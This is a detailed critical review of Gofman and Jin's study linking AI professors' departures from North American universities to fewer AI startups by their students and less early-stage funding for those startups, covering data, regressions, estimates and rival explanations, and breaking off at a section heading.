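# Gofman and Jin's study of AI professors leaving universities and their students' startups

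## The question and how the data were collected

When professors of artificial intelligence (AI) at North American universities moved to industry, students who graduated from those universities some years later founded fewer AI startups, and those startups raised less money in their first rounds of investment. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin reported both results in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2024. Gofman works at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of Rochester. Jin, formerly his doctoral student, is at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. The numbers below come from Gofman and Jin's manuscript of the same title, dated 31 July 2022, in which they already thank the journal's editor and two referees. Its abstract is nearly identical to the published one, but anyone quoting a figure should check it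 against the article.

### Must an AI founder know AI?

Gofman began working on the subject around 2017, when he noticed news stories about professors leaving for large technology companies or their own startups. In *The AI brain drain*, a post for Rochester's business school, he asked whether future founders need to learn from AI professors or can study general management and hire specialists (Gofman, 2021). Famous cases support both answers. Sergey Brin and Larry Page studied AI at university before founding Google, while Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg dropped out. Free AI software, published code and online courses also make it less obvious that founders need professors. If founders can hire people with the knowledge, the loss of a professor should not affect the number of startups.

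The Stanford economist Edward Lazear made the best-known case for the generalist in *Entrepreneurship* (2003). In his model, a person has two skills, x₁ and x₂. An employee can specialise, and so earns according to the stronger skill, max[x₁, x₂]. A founder needs both skills, so the weaker one limits earnings to λ × min[x₁, x₂], where λ is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. People found companies when they would earn more as founders than as employees. Lazear's example is two people who each score 1200 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. One scores 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other scores 600 in each. If the scores represent the two skills, the person with equal scores earns more as a founder whenever λ is above 1, while the other needs a λ above 2.

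Lazear tested the idea on about 5,000 alumni of Stanford's business school. Of those with fewer than three earlier job roles, 3% were founders, compared with 29% of those with more than 16. Founders had also taken a more varied set of courses. In the abstract of a September 2003 draft, Lazear wrote that "Entrepreneurs are not technical innovators", but he left that sentence out of the abstract of the published article, Lazear (2005).

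Gofman and Jin argue that Lazear's finding does not apply to every academic field, and that in AI, deep knowledge of the subject matters. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Lazear wrote that founders "must know enough about a field to hire specialists intelligently", and Gofman and Jin suggest that AI teaching may help founders tell strong job applicants from weak ones. Lazear's formula also allows for their result, since a founder whose weakest skill is AI does worse by learning less of it. A fall in AI startups after professors leave would therefore be evidence against the idea that a founder can know no AI and hire people who do, but it would not refute the theory of balanced skills. Lazear also tested that theory on business graduates, whereas only 5% of the AI founders in Gofman and Jin's study have an MBA as their highest degree.

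### Counting the professors who left

Gofman and Jin use "brain drain", which normally refers to skilled people emigrating, to describe AI professors moving from universities to industry. They count a professor as leaving if they take a company job or found a startup, even if they keep their university post.

Gofman and Jin count only professors who have tenure or are on track for it. Tenure is a near-permanent appointment that a university grants after a trial period of several years. They class assistant professors as untenured and associate and full professors as tenured. The distinction matters because an untenured professor may leave after being refused tenure, but a tenured one has usually chosen to leave. Tenured professors are also more likely to supervise doctoral students.

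No register of AI professors' moves to industry existed, so Gofman and Jin built one from LinkedIn. They used Google to find LinkedIn profiles containing "Professor" and a term such as "Machine Learning" or "Computer Vision". To catch people this search missed, they also looked up 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) between 2008 and 2018. The two searches produced 14,532 profiles. They dropped people who had only ever been adjunct, clinical or research professors, which left 4,086. They then checked which of these people had moved to a company or added a company post, and used the start date of the industry job as the date of departure.

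They found 211 departures between 2004 and 2018:

- 149 professors joined companies and 62 founded startups.
- 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept a post there.
- 143 had tenure and 68 did not.

A professor who takes a part-time company job while keeping a full professorship therefore counts the same as one who resigns. A third of the professors counted as leaving were still on the faculty, at least formally.

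To estimate how many professors their searches missed, Gofman and Jin compared their sample with the AI faculty listed on four universities' websites. They had found 78% of the professors at Stanford, 70% at MIT, 65% at the University of Texas at Austin and 73% at the University of California, San Diego, an average of about 71%. Of the 38 professors missing across the four universities, 29 had no LinkedIn profile. Gofman and Jin conclude that coverage of this order should not bias the sample in a particular direction, but the check is not enough to support that conclusion. Faculty pages list current faculty, so the check measures how well the method finds professors who stayed or kept a post. Someone who resigned in 2012 would normally no longer be on the page, so the check cannot show how many such people the searches missed. People who move to companies may well be more likely to use LinkedIn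 than people who stay, which would put coverage of leavers above 71%, but nobody has shown this.

Gofman and Jin divide the number of AI professors who leave a university each year by its total number of AI professors that year, so that losing one professor out of three counts for more than losing one out of forty. The totals come from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications and counts only tenured and tenure-track staff. The departure rate is the average of these yearly figures over several years, because leaves of absence and side ventures make the exact year of a departure hard to determine. The analysis repeatedly uses two periods, an early window four to six years before a student's graduation and a late window one to three years before it. Many students had not yet enrolled during the early window, so they would never have met a professor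 who left then.

A university in the sample had only about seven AI professors on average and never more than 45. If one of seven leaves, the university loses 14% of its AI faculty that year, or about 5% averaged over three years. In at least half of all cases the departure rate is zero. The count of leavers comes from LinkedIn and the count of AI faculty from publication records, so every leaver the LinkedIn search missed makes a university's loss look smaller than it was.

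### When they left and where they went

Gofman and Jin found one departure in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Part of the increase may come from the method. The conference lists start in 2008, so the study was less likely to find a professor who left in 2005 and stopped reviewing papers. But this seems very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The leavers also became more prominent. Between 2005 and 2011 they accounted for around 5% of the citations to AI professors at their universities, and by 2018 for almost 19%. The 2018 figure is an average over the 21 universities that lost at least one professor that year, and it counts only citations to professors in the LinkedIn sample. It does not mean that academic AI as a whole lost a fifth of its influence that year.

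Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors, 16, all of them tenured. The University of Washington lost 12, eight of them tenured, and the University of California, Berkeley came third. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 professors, Amazon 16, Microsoft 12 and Facebook eight. A few went to banks. Of the 211 professors, 91 worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which is behind most recent progress in AI. Gofman and Jin identified these professors from their websites and publication lists.

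Higher pay is the obvious reason for professors to leave, along with computing power and data that universities cannot match. Startups founded by professors raised an average of $23 million in less than two years. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. They tracked 42,000 AI researchers by linking publications to US Census employment records, which do not depend on researchers having LinkedIn pages. These records would be a good starting point for repeating Gofman and Jin's study.

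The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, extends Gofman and Jin's series by one year. It shows their count of departures falling from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, though their later manuscript gives 40 for 2018. Their data end well before the departures of 2026, for which there are only press reports. In July 2026, Zhang's *Top US Professors Leave in Droves for AI Giants*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, cited the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez as saying that departures had risen sharply that year. By September, Stanford's business school dean, Sarah Soule, had also said she worried about losing faculty to AI, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

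### Finding the founders

Gofman and Jin took their data on students' startups from Crunchbase, a database that relies partly on contributions from users. It includes companies without venture capital, which some rival databases leave out, and it tags each company with keywords. Gofman and Jin count a company as an AI startup if it has at least one of twelve tags, including "machine learning", "computer vision", "robotics", "image processing" and "semantic web". This broad definition would include a company that builds warehouse robots with conventional control software, and it might include one that added a fashionable tag to its profile. If the sample contains many such companies, knowledge of AI should matter less to the startups in it overall, which would tend to hide an effect of professors' departures.

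Gofman and Jin define an AI founder as a graduate who started an AI startup after receiving their highest degree, and they assign each founder to the university that granted that degree. This rule ensures that founders finished their education before starting their companies. It also excludes college dropouts like Gates and Zuckerberg, who would be the best evidence that professors are dispensable.

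The sample has 504 AI founders, who started 432 companies. For comparison, Gofman and Jin collected data on 1,531 founders of 1,394 other information technology (IT) startups that had tags such as "software" or "internet" but none of the AI tags. Departures of AI professors should not affect this group, so a drop there would suggest another cause.

All of them graduated between 2010 and 2018 from one of 84 universities. The sample starts in 2010 because the data on professors begin in 2004 and have to cover the six years before graduation. Gofman and Jin chose universities with at least one AI founder among their 2004 to 2009 graduates. They wanted to reduce noise, since most universities have no AI faculty, but this meant selecting universities by an earlier value of the outcome they were studying. The results therefore apply to universities with some record of producing AI founders, and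 we can learn little from them about a university that is trying to produce its first.

The startup data run only to 2020, and AI founders took 2.4 years on average after graduating to start their companies, so the data miss many future founders from recent classes, such as that of 2018. Professor departures peaked in those same years. A simple comparison over time would therefore show departures rising and founders falling even if the two were unrelated, so Gofman and Jin compare universities within the same graduation year.

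AI founders are rare even at these universities, averaging 0.67 per university and graduation year, with a maximum of 11. The manuscript's text gives Stanford 125 AI founders and MIT 113 among graduates of 2010 to 2018, but this must be an error, because nine years at 11 a year make 99 at most. The appendix dates the same counts to 2004 to 2018, so they can't be quoted as shares of the 504.

AI founders have more formal education than other IT founders, and more of it in technical subjects, as these figures from Gofman and Jin show:

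| | AI founders | Other IT founders |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree: PhD | 26% | 9% |
| Highest degree: master's other than MBA | 34% | 26% |
| Highest degree: MBA | 5% | 8% |
| Highest degree: bachelor's | 26% | 43% |
| Degree in computer science | 31% | 23% |
| Graduated from a university with a top-10 computer science department | 18% | 7% |
| Founded the company alone | 19% | 25% |
| Founded it in the university's city | 13% | 15% |

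Gofman and Jin read this as a sign that AI startups draw on specialised knowledge. That reading fits the finding, but someone who has spent five years on a doctorate in machine learning is also more likely to want to start an AI company, whatever the doctorate taught them.

Startups raise money in rounds. Pre-seed and seed money typically pays for a first product, and series A is usually the first large round from venture capital firms. Gofman and Jin add these rounds together as early-stage funding, because 77% of the AI startups with known funding had not gone past series A by 2020. AI startups raised an average of $8.3 million at this stage, compared with $4.8 million for other IT startups. Within AI, the average series-A round was $9.3 million for founders with a bachelor's degree, $12.4 million for those with a master's, $16.1 million for those with a PhD and $19.8 million for professors.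 In the seed round, however, founders with master's degrees raised slightly more than those with PhDs. Crunchbase has usable amounts for only 276 of the 432 AI startups, although 367 had received outside money, so the funding results are based on much less data than the counts of founders.

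## How the effect was estimated and how large it is

Gofman and Jin ran two main regressions. One relates a university's departure rate to the number of AI founders among its later graduates, and the other relates it to the money those founders raised.

### The regression for founders

The first regression has one observation for each university and graduation year. With 84 universities and nine years, that makes 756:

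ln(1 + Fⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βDⱼₜ + φRⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

- Fⱼₜ is the number of AI founders who graduated from university j in year t.
- Dⱼₜ is the university's departure rate over the six years before graduation. A negative β means fewer founders after more departures.
- αₜ and θⱼ are fixed effects, terms that absorb whatever all universities share in one year and whatever stays constant at one university. αₜ allows for the shorter time that the class of 2018 had to start companies. θⱼ allows for lasting advantages such as being near Silicon Valley.
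- Rⱼₜ is the rank of the computer science department on CSRankings, which can change from year to year.
- εⱼₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

β depends on whether a university that lost more of its AI professors than usual later produced fewer founders than usual, compared with other universities in the same years. The fixed effects account for constant differences between universities, such as Stanford always producing more founders than most.

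Gofman and Jin took logarithms because the counts are very lopsided, with no AI founders in at least half of the 756 observations. They added one to each count first, since zero has no logarithm, but this makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

Gofman and Jin also replaced the most extreme 1% of values at each end of every variable with less extreme ones. This caps the rate of tenured departures in the early window at 0.067, the rate for a department of five that loses one professor. A department of three that lost one professor would be assigned the same rate.

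### The regression for funding

In the second regression, each observation is a founder paired with a startup, and the outcome is the logarithm of the startup's early-stage funding. The regression includes fixed effects for the founder's university, the startup's city and the year the startup began. It controls for the department's rank, the number of founders, and whether any founder has a PhD, a master's degree, or a degree in computer science or another technical subject. The manuscript's text also lists the number of investors as a control, but the notes to the results table do not. This is worth checking in the published article, because departures could reduce funding partly by discouraging investors, and controlling for the number of investors would remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

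The regression uses 238 pairs, fewer than the 276 AI startups with known funding, even though many startups have several founders. Gofman and Jin do not explain the gap. The software most likely dropped founders who were the only ones from their university or city, because a fixed effect leaves no one to compare them with. The regression also excludes startups that raised no money, so it cannot show whether departures made it harder to raise any.

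The regression has no fixed effect for graduation year. Two people who founded companies in 2017 may have graduated in different years, such as 2011 and 2016. The later graduate has had less time to gain experience and comes from a class that followed more departures, which could make departures look worse for funding than they were. However, the same distortion should then appear for IT startups outside AI, and it does not.

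### The main estimates

The table shows the estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets to indicate their uncertainty. Each true value plausibly lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

| Departures | AI founders | Early-stage funding |
|---|---|---|
| All, both windows together | −2.289 (0.979) | −16.276 (7.064) |
| All, early window | −1.929 (0.830) | −18.806 (5.595) |
| All, late window | −1.079 (0.546) | −4.725 (4.280) |
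| Tenured, early window | −3.901 (1.065) | −18.92 (5.821) |
| Tenured, late window | −0.823 (0.578) | −7.902 (3.600) |
| Untenured, early window | 0.157 (1.848) | 13.801 (20.659) |
| Untenured, late window | −2.811 (2.193) | 24.453 (20.430) |

The clearest results are for tenured professors who left four to six years before the students graduated, with both estimates more than three standard errors from zero. The estimate for founders stayed between −3.6 and −5.4 when Gofman and Jin tried ten other samples of universities, chosen by how many AI professors each had.

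The contrast with the late window is less certain. For founders, the two tenured estimates differ by about two and a half standard errors, if we treat them as independent. For funding, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the late-window estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level (chance alone would produce an estimate this large less than one time in twenty). Gofman and Jin nevertheless describe the late-window effect on funding as not significant in the manuscript's introduction.

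Gofman and Jin address this by leaving out founders with master's degrees, whose programmes are so short that they may have missed a professor who left in the late window. The late-window estimate is then no longer significant, and they conclude that departures before enrolment drive most of the funding effect. This is weak support for their conclusion, because the estimate grew in magnitude, from −7.902 to −11.129, and lost significance because its standard error more than doubled, to 8.457, in a sample of 138.

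The data are too limited to establish Gofman and Jin's claim that untenured departures have "no effect" on founders. Over both windows together, the untenured estimate is −1.746 with a standard error of 3.189, which is compatible with no effect and also with a larger negative effect than the tenured estimate of −2.596.

### What "5%" and "20%" refer to

Gofman and Jin summarise their results by the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the departure rate. The standard deviation, a common measure of how much a variable differs from case to case, is 0.012 for tenured departures in the early window. Multiplying this by the coefficient of −3.901 and undoing the logarithm gives a fall of 4.6%, which their introduction describes as "nearly 5%". The same steps give a 20% fall in funding, or $1.66 million of the average $8.3 million.

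A rise of 0.012 is small. It is equivalent to a department with 28 AI professors losing one tenured professor during the three years. An average department has seven, so the smallest possible rise in its rate, from losing one professor, is four times as large.

In the manuscript's results section, Gofman and Jin calculate "about 5%" differently, using the tenured estimate for both windows together and a standard deviation of 0.02. The summary table lists that standard deviation as 0.015, which would make the fall 3.8%. For late-window funding, they use an estimate of −7.09 in the text and get 17%, or $1.41 million, but the estimate in the results table is −7.902, which would give about 19%, or $1.5 million. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but anyone quoting the figures should take them from the published article.

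### A worked example

The effect of one professor leaving is easier to picture, although Gofman and Jin do not calculate it. If a department has seven AI professors and loses one with tenure five years before a class graduates, its departure rate for the early window is a third of 1/7, or 0.048.

For founders, 0.048 × −3.901 is −0.186, which means that one plus the number of founders falls by about 17%. If the university could have expected two founders from that class, this sum falls from 3 to about 2.5, which leaves about 1.5 founders, a quarter fewer than expected. For funding, 0.048 × −18.92 is −0.90, a fall of about 59%.

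The estimated effects are large for one resignation but imprecise. The ranges within two standard errors of the estimates are 8% to 25% for one plus the number of founders and 29% to 77% for funding.

Gofman and Jin also ran both regressions with a yes/no measure, which equals one if any professor of the relevant kind left during the window and zero otherwise. For tenured departures in the early window, the estimates are −0.218 (0.055) for founders and −0.632 (0.239) for funding, or falls of about 20% and 47%. These are close to the results in the worked example, which suggests that those results don't depend on a few extreme departure rates. However, the yes/no measure treats losing one professor in forty the same as losing one in five.

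When Gofman and Jin count all departures over the six years, the funding estimate drops to −0.195, with a standard error of 0.247, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. They describe the results with this measure as "qualitatively unchanged", which is too generous for the funding result.

### The trouble with adding one

The 5% figure is the fall in one plus the number of founders, not in the number of founders itself. The sample average is 0.667 founders per graduating class, so one plus the number is 1.667. A fall of 4.6% brings that to about 1.59, which leaves 0.59 founders. That is about 11% fewer founders, more than twice the headline figure, and amounts to one fewer founder for every 13 graduating classes.

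The 11% figure cannot simply replace the 5% figure either, because the conversion depends on how many founders a university was expected to have. For a university with two expected founders, the same estimate means a fall of about 7%. In the worked example, a university with fewer than 0.2 expected founders would end up with a negative number.

This was a common way to handle counts in finance. In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) found that 25 of 44 papers on company patents in three leading finance journals had used it. They show that one cannot recover the percentage change in the count itself from such a regression, and that even the sign can sometimes be wrong. When they re-estimated results from six published papers with another method, three changed sign. Gofman and Jin's study was not among the six, so this is a reason to re-run their regression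 but not evidence that their sign is wrong.

Chen and Roth (2022) identify a more basic problem in *Logs with zeros?*. A change from zero to one has no percentage equivalent, so any method that takes logarithms of counts with zeros must give that step an arbitrary size. With ln(1 + F), going from no founders to one counts as 0.69, and going from five to six counts as 0.15. If Gofman and Jin had added 0.01 instead of one, the first step would have counted as 4.6 and the second as 0.18. Chen and Roth prove that when a cause affects whether the outcome is zero, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by changing the units or the added constant. Their result covers ordinary regressions and causes that vary continuously, such as a departure rate.

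Because many of the founder counts were zero, Gofman and Jin repeated the regression with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(F + √(F² + 1)), which is defined at zero. Their main estimate became −5.032 (1.377), and they concluded that the results were unaffected. But Chen and Roth show that this function has the same problem as ln(1 + F). The check could also hardly have failed, because for counts between one and 11 the function is always 1.24 to 1.31 times ln(1 + F). The new estimate was therefore bound to be larger by about that factor, and it is 1.29 times the old one. Read as a percentage, the effect would rise from 4.6% to 5.9% with no change in the data.

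Cohn and colleagues recommend Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count. It can handle zeros without adding anything to the counts, and it allows fixed effects. It would estimate the percentage change in founders directly, although universities with no AI founders in any of the nine years would drop out. The 2022 manuscript and its appendix contain no Poisson regression. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, found that other methods can do much better than Poisson when data contain many zeros and some observations are much more variable than others. In their tests, Poisson was close to the best choice for company defaults but far from it for patents. These results are a reason to re-estimate the founder result with several methods, along with a simple regression of whether a university had any AI founder.

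The funding regression avoids this problem because every startup in it raised money. Its percentages can still be misleading if departures also make funding more or less variable, which Cohn and colleagues show biases a regression on logarithms.

### Which professors and which students

The estimate over the full six years is −9.066 (3.492) for deep-learning professors and −1.462 (1.048) for other AI professors. In the department of seven, losing one deep-learning professor at any time in those six years would reduce one plus the number of founders by about 19%, compared with about 3% for losing one of the other AI professors.

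Top-10 departments account for most of the effect of tenured departures. Gofman and Jin added a term for departures from universities whose computer science departments ranked in the top 10 that year, and its estimate is −10.569 (3.195). With that term included, the estimate for all other universities is −0.652 (1.054), which is close to zero. Yet 82% of the AI founders graduated from those other universities. The manuscript does not split the early window by rank, so departures in that window could still have an effect at those universities. But the worked example may well overstate the effect at an ordinary department of seven.

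The estimates also differ by the student's highest degree:

| Founders' highest degree | Deep-learning departures | Extra effect of tenured departures at top-10 departments |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −2.541 (1.984) | −4.562 (2.951) |
| Master's | −6.016 (2.471) | −6.875 (2.769) |
| PhD | −5.771 (1.919) | −6.870 (3.387) |

Gofman and Jin conclude that graduate students suffer more, partly because the estimates for bachelor's graduates are significantly smaller than those for all founders. Adding one to the counts undermines this comparison. Bachelor's graduates are only about a quarter of AI founders, so their counts are closer to zero, and the same percentage fall produces a much smaller estimate. Under Cohn and colleagues' formula, the same percentage effect that gives a deep-learning estimate of −9.1 for all founders would give about −3.3 for bachelor's graduates, close to the −2.5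 in the table. It is fairer to compare bachelor's graduates with PhD graduates, who are also about a quarter of founders. The estimate for PhD graduates is larger, but the difference is only slightly more than one standard error.

According to the AI Index, an earlier version of the study also found that the harm was greater when universities replaced departing professors with untenured professors or with professors from lower-ranked schools. The 2022 manuscript does not include this finding.

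### Which years' departures count

The early window covers 2004 to 2006 for the class of 2010, the first in the sample, and 2012 to 2014 for the class of 2018, the last. The strongest estimates therefore depend only on departures between 2004 and 2014. Departures from 2006 to 2012 carry the most weight because each falls in the early window of three classes, while a departure in 2004 or 2014 falls in the early window of only one.

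Far fewer professors left in those years than later. MIT IDE's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, a summary of that year's AI Index from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives 15 departures for 2012, well under half the number in 2018. The average tenured departure rate in the early window is only 0.003, the same as if one observation in sixteen had lost one professor out of seven and the rest had lost none. The 756 observations therefore contain much less information about departures than one would expect from a sample of that size.

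The late window for the class of 2018 ends in 2017, so neither regression includes the 40 departures of 2018, almost a fifth of the total. The 40 departures of 2017 count only in that class's late window. Gofman and Jin's estimates of harm therefore come almost entirely from professors who left before the surge they documented in 2017 and 2018.

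## Checking whether the departures caused the decline

The surest test of whether departures reduce student entrepreneurship would be to move AI professors from randomly chosen universities to industry and count how many students later start companies. Gofman and Jin acknowledge that "we cannot randomly pull professors from academia to the industry", but argue that their findings still support a causal interpretation. They say professors left mainly for pay, data and computing power, which have little to do with how many companies students will start. They also report that the decline affected AI startups but not other IT startups, and that it came years after the departures.

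Gofman and Jin's preferred explanation for the harm is that departures left future founders knowing less about AI. A student who learns a new technique may see a problem it could solve, and one who already has an idea may need the skills to build it. Gofman and Jin did not observe what students learned. They infer the loss of knowledge because the estimates are largest among deep-learning professors, top-10 departments and founders with graduate degrees. In the Rochester post, Gofman wrote that "specialized knowledge is a critical factor in founders' success". The abstract of the published article is worded more cautiously, describing lost knowledge as "the most consistent explanation".

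Trouble at the university or a boom in demand for AI talent could explain the results, in which case the departures did not cause the decline. The departures could also have caused the decline because students lost contacts with investors, followed their professors or chose other universities, rather than because founders knew less.

### Trouble at the university or in its city

A university in financial difficulty might lose professors and also produce fewer founders. Financial difficulty should hurt all kinds of IT startups, so Gofman and Jin repeated both regressions for IT startups outside AI. None of their nine measures of departures had a statistically significant effect on the number of founders or on funding.

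For funding, the contrast between AI startups and other IT startups is convincing. The estimate for tenured departures in the early window is −18.92 for AI startups and 0.225 for other IT startups, where the standard error is 4.843. An effect on other IT startups more than about half the size of the effect on AI startups would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

The contrast between AI founders and other IT founders is weak when the outcome is the number of founders. The estimate for other IT founders is −2.998 with a standard error of 2.385, so the true value could plausibly be zero or as large as the −3.901 for AI founders. The two estimates are also hard to compare because the study adds one to the counts, and universities averaged two other IT founders per graduating class but only 0.67 AI founders. At those averages, a rise of one standard deviation in the departure rate goes with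 about 5% fewer other IT founders and 11% fewer AI founders, though Gofman and Jin do not make this conversion. If the 5% is real, general trouble at the university could account for part of the decline in AI founders. Alternatively, people who start ordinary software companies may also learn from AI professors, which would make them a poor comparison group.

A problem that affected only AI, such as a laboratory losing a large grant or a department shifting its hiring to other fields, could lead professors to leave and students to learn less AI without affecting other IT startups. Controlling for the department's rank would account for some of this, but the comparison with other IT startups would not.

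Gofman and Jin also consider whether trouble in the university's city, such as a weak local economy, could explain the decline. They report that 87% of AI founders started their companies elsewhere and that departures affected these founders more than those who stayed. For all departures over six years, the estimates are −2.409 (0.942) for founders who moved away and −0.228 (0.383) for local ones. But for tenured departures in the early window, which produce the study's clearest results, the two estimates are close, at −2.811 (0.913) for founders who moved away and −2.145 (0.825) for local ones.

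Only 13% of founders were local, an average of fewer than 0.1 per class at each university, so similar estimates for local founders and those who moved away imply very different percentage declines. The same rise in the departure rate is associated with roughly 9% fewer founders who moved away and 32% fewer local founders. These conversions are rough, but they do not support the claim that local founders were less affected. The effect on founders who moved away is still evidence that problems in the university's city cannot fully explain the decline.

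The same figures weaken Gofman and Jin's case against lost investor contacts as an explanation. Professors may introduce students to venture capitalists, and Gofman and Jin reason that most of these would be local. They consider lost contacts an unlikely explanation because the decline was larger among founders who moved away. If local founders lost more in percentage terms, the same reasoning would support the explanation. A professor in Pittsburgh may also know investors in California, so founders who moved could lose contacts too. Gofman and Jin also compared local and other founders only by number, not by funding, where investor contacts should matter most.

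Gofman and Jin have a better argument against the idea that students mainly lost lessons in leadership or management. Deep-learning professors account for most of the effect, and there is no obvious reason why they would teach management better than other AI professors. They may well have had better contacts, though, since investors were keen on deep learning.

### Did the professors leave before the students arrived?

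Several of Gofman and Jin's arguments depend on when professors left. They argue that students whose professor left in the late window had already learned something, while departures in the early window, four to six years before graduation, mostly happened before the students enrolled.

This is often wrong for doctoral students, who make up 26% of AI founders. Computer and information science graduates in 2014 finished their doctorates a median of 5.7 years after starting the programme, and 2019 graduates took 5.8 years, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. A typical 2014 graduate therefore started in 2008. The early window for that class runs from 2008 to 2010, so any professor who left in 2009 or 2010 did so after the student had arrived.

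Master's programmes, by contrast, are so short that students may miss even a professor who left in the late window. If missing a professor is what reduces startup founding, some late departures should affect master's students as much as early ones. Gofman and Jin could have tested this by estimating the two windows separately for each degree, but their estimates of founder numbers by degree combine all six years.

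The contrast between the windows also depends on which universities are in the sample. Among the 42 universities that had at least three AI professors in 2004, the estimate for tenured departures in the late window is statistically significant, at −2.924 (1.259). The early estimate is still larger in magnitude, at −5.382 (1.209), but the two differ by only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat them as independent. So late departures may well have reduced the number of founders at universities with established AI groups.

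### Students following their professors

Departing professors may have hired students who would otherwise have founded companies. Gofman and Jin reply that professors would mostly hire students they had taught, so late departures should have had the larger effect. This argument is reasonable for master's students, but many doctoral students would have known a professor who left in the early window. A third of the professors also kept a university post and could have continued recruiting students for years.

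Gofman and Jin concede that professors might hire more people later, after a promotion or after their startups raise money. They think promotion matters less for leading professors, because companies hire them to run laboratories from the start. They also find the largest effect at top-10 departments. But a new laboratory takes years to grow, so its head may also hire more people later, and companies didn't hire every professor from a top department to run one.

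Gofman and Jin added the money raised by professors' startups to the regression for founder numbers. If professors used this money to hire away potential founders, more money should mean fewer student startups. The estimates are −0.006 (0.004) for money raised in the late window and −0.016 (0.015) for the early window, and neither is statistically significant. Including these funding variables moves the main estimate only slightly, from −3.901 to −3.684.

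This test has little power because the amounts hardly vary. In the summary table, the median equals the minimum in both windows, so at least half of the observations have the same value. The minimums are $5 million and $11 million, although one would expect zero for a university whose professors had founded no companies, and the manuscript does not explain this. Even so, the late-window estimate implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised lowers one plus the number of founders by about 3%, which is not trivial compared with the main effect of 4.6%. The test also leaves out the 149 professors who joined existing companies, which may have done most of the hiring.

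In their conclusion, Gofman and Jin say that students founded fewer AI startups after losing professors with more applicable knowledge, which they measure by the total funding the professors' startups raised up to 2020. Neither the manuscript nor its appendix has a table showing this. The result would also fit the hiring explanation, since startups that raise more money can hire more people.

### Better students going elsewhere

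Talented applicants may avoid a university that has lost its AI professors. To check this, Gofman and Jin identified 424 AI doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships between 2010 and 2018 from 11 programmes, including those of the US National Science Foundation, Google and Nvidia. They counted only awards made within two years of enrolment, so that the university's own training would have less effect on who won.

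Gofman and Jin found no detectable drop in fellowship winners after departures. For tenured departures in the three years before enrolment, the estimates are 0.235 (0.215) for awards in the year of enrolment, 0.117 (0.312) for awards up to a year later and 1.229 (0.745) for awards up to two years later. All three are positive, and they are precise enough that a fall as large as the founder result is very unlikely. This is their most informative test of rival explanations, at least for doctoral students who win fellowships.

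The fellowship evidence doesn't cover master's students, who are the largest group of AI founders, at 34%. Gofman and Jin chose doctoral students because they work most closely with professors and so have the most reason to care who leaves. But master's students choose a university for a short course that many pay for themselves, and they may well avoid one that has lost its best-known teachers. Fellowship committees also look for promising researchers, who aren't necessarily the most likely to start companies. And some of the fellowships came from companies that were hiring professors. If those companies favoured universities where they had connections, the awards could hide a fall in the quality of applicants.

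Departures could also reduce the number of AI students without changing how much each one learns. A department with fewer AI professors may admit fewer doctoral students, and the regression counts founders without adjusting for the number of graduates. A drop in student numbers could therefore explain the drop in founders, but it would not explain why the remaining founders raised less money.

### Demand for AI talent

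Companies may have wanted AI expertise from particular universities and hired both professors and graduates from them. A graduate with a very good job offer has less reason to start a company. Given the fixed effects in the regression, this demand could explain the results only if it rose more for some universities than for others.

Gofman and Jin consider the possibility that a professor's departure alerts recruiters to a university's AI talent. They doubt that recruiters would need four to six years to respond, and they note that the effect is largest at top-10 departments, which recruiters already knew. Both are good replies. However, demand for a university's AI talent could also have risen and stayed high, so that companies hired a professor in, say, 2010 and a graduate in 2015 without being slow to notice either. Demand could easily have risen most at the top departments, which would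 explain why the effect is largest there.

The comparison with other IT startups does not rule out rising demand for AI skills as the cause, because that demand need not affect people starting other kinds of companies. It could even explain the fall in funding, if the most capable potential founders took jobs and left weaker ones to start companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that young AI researchers were moving to large established firms, but this pattern across the field does not show that such moves were more common at universities that lost professors.

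Lasting demand seems to me the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. If it explained the decline, the estimates should be about as large for late departures as for early ones. The main estimates are larger for early departures, which is the main evidence against this explanation, but the estimates for universities with established AI groups show that the difference is not very reliable. Data on graduates' first jobs would be a better test, but Gofman and Jin have none.

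### Comparing tenured and untenured professors

Gofman and Jin also support the knowledge-transfer explanation by noting that the effect is statistically significant for tenured professors but not for untenured ones. Losing a tenured professor, who typically has a larger laboratory, should deprive students of more knowledge. But the untenured estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect, and showing that the two effects differ requires testing the difference between them.

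The data do not establish that losing a tenured professor is worse than losing an untenured one. In the early window, the founder estimates for the two groups differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Over both windows together, they differ by only a quarter of a standard error. These calculations treat the estimates as independent, which is reasonable for the early window because the two departure rates are almost uncorrelated.

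The evidence is stronger for deep learning, where the difference from other AI professors is about two standard errors, and for top-10 departments, where Gofman and Jin tested the difference directly. But lost investor contacts or rising demand could also explain both patterns.

### Checks missing from the manuscript

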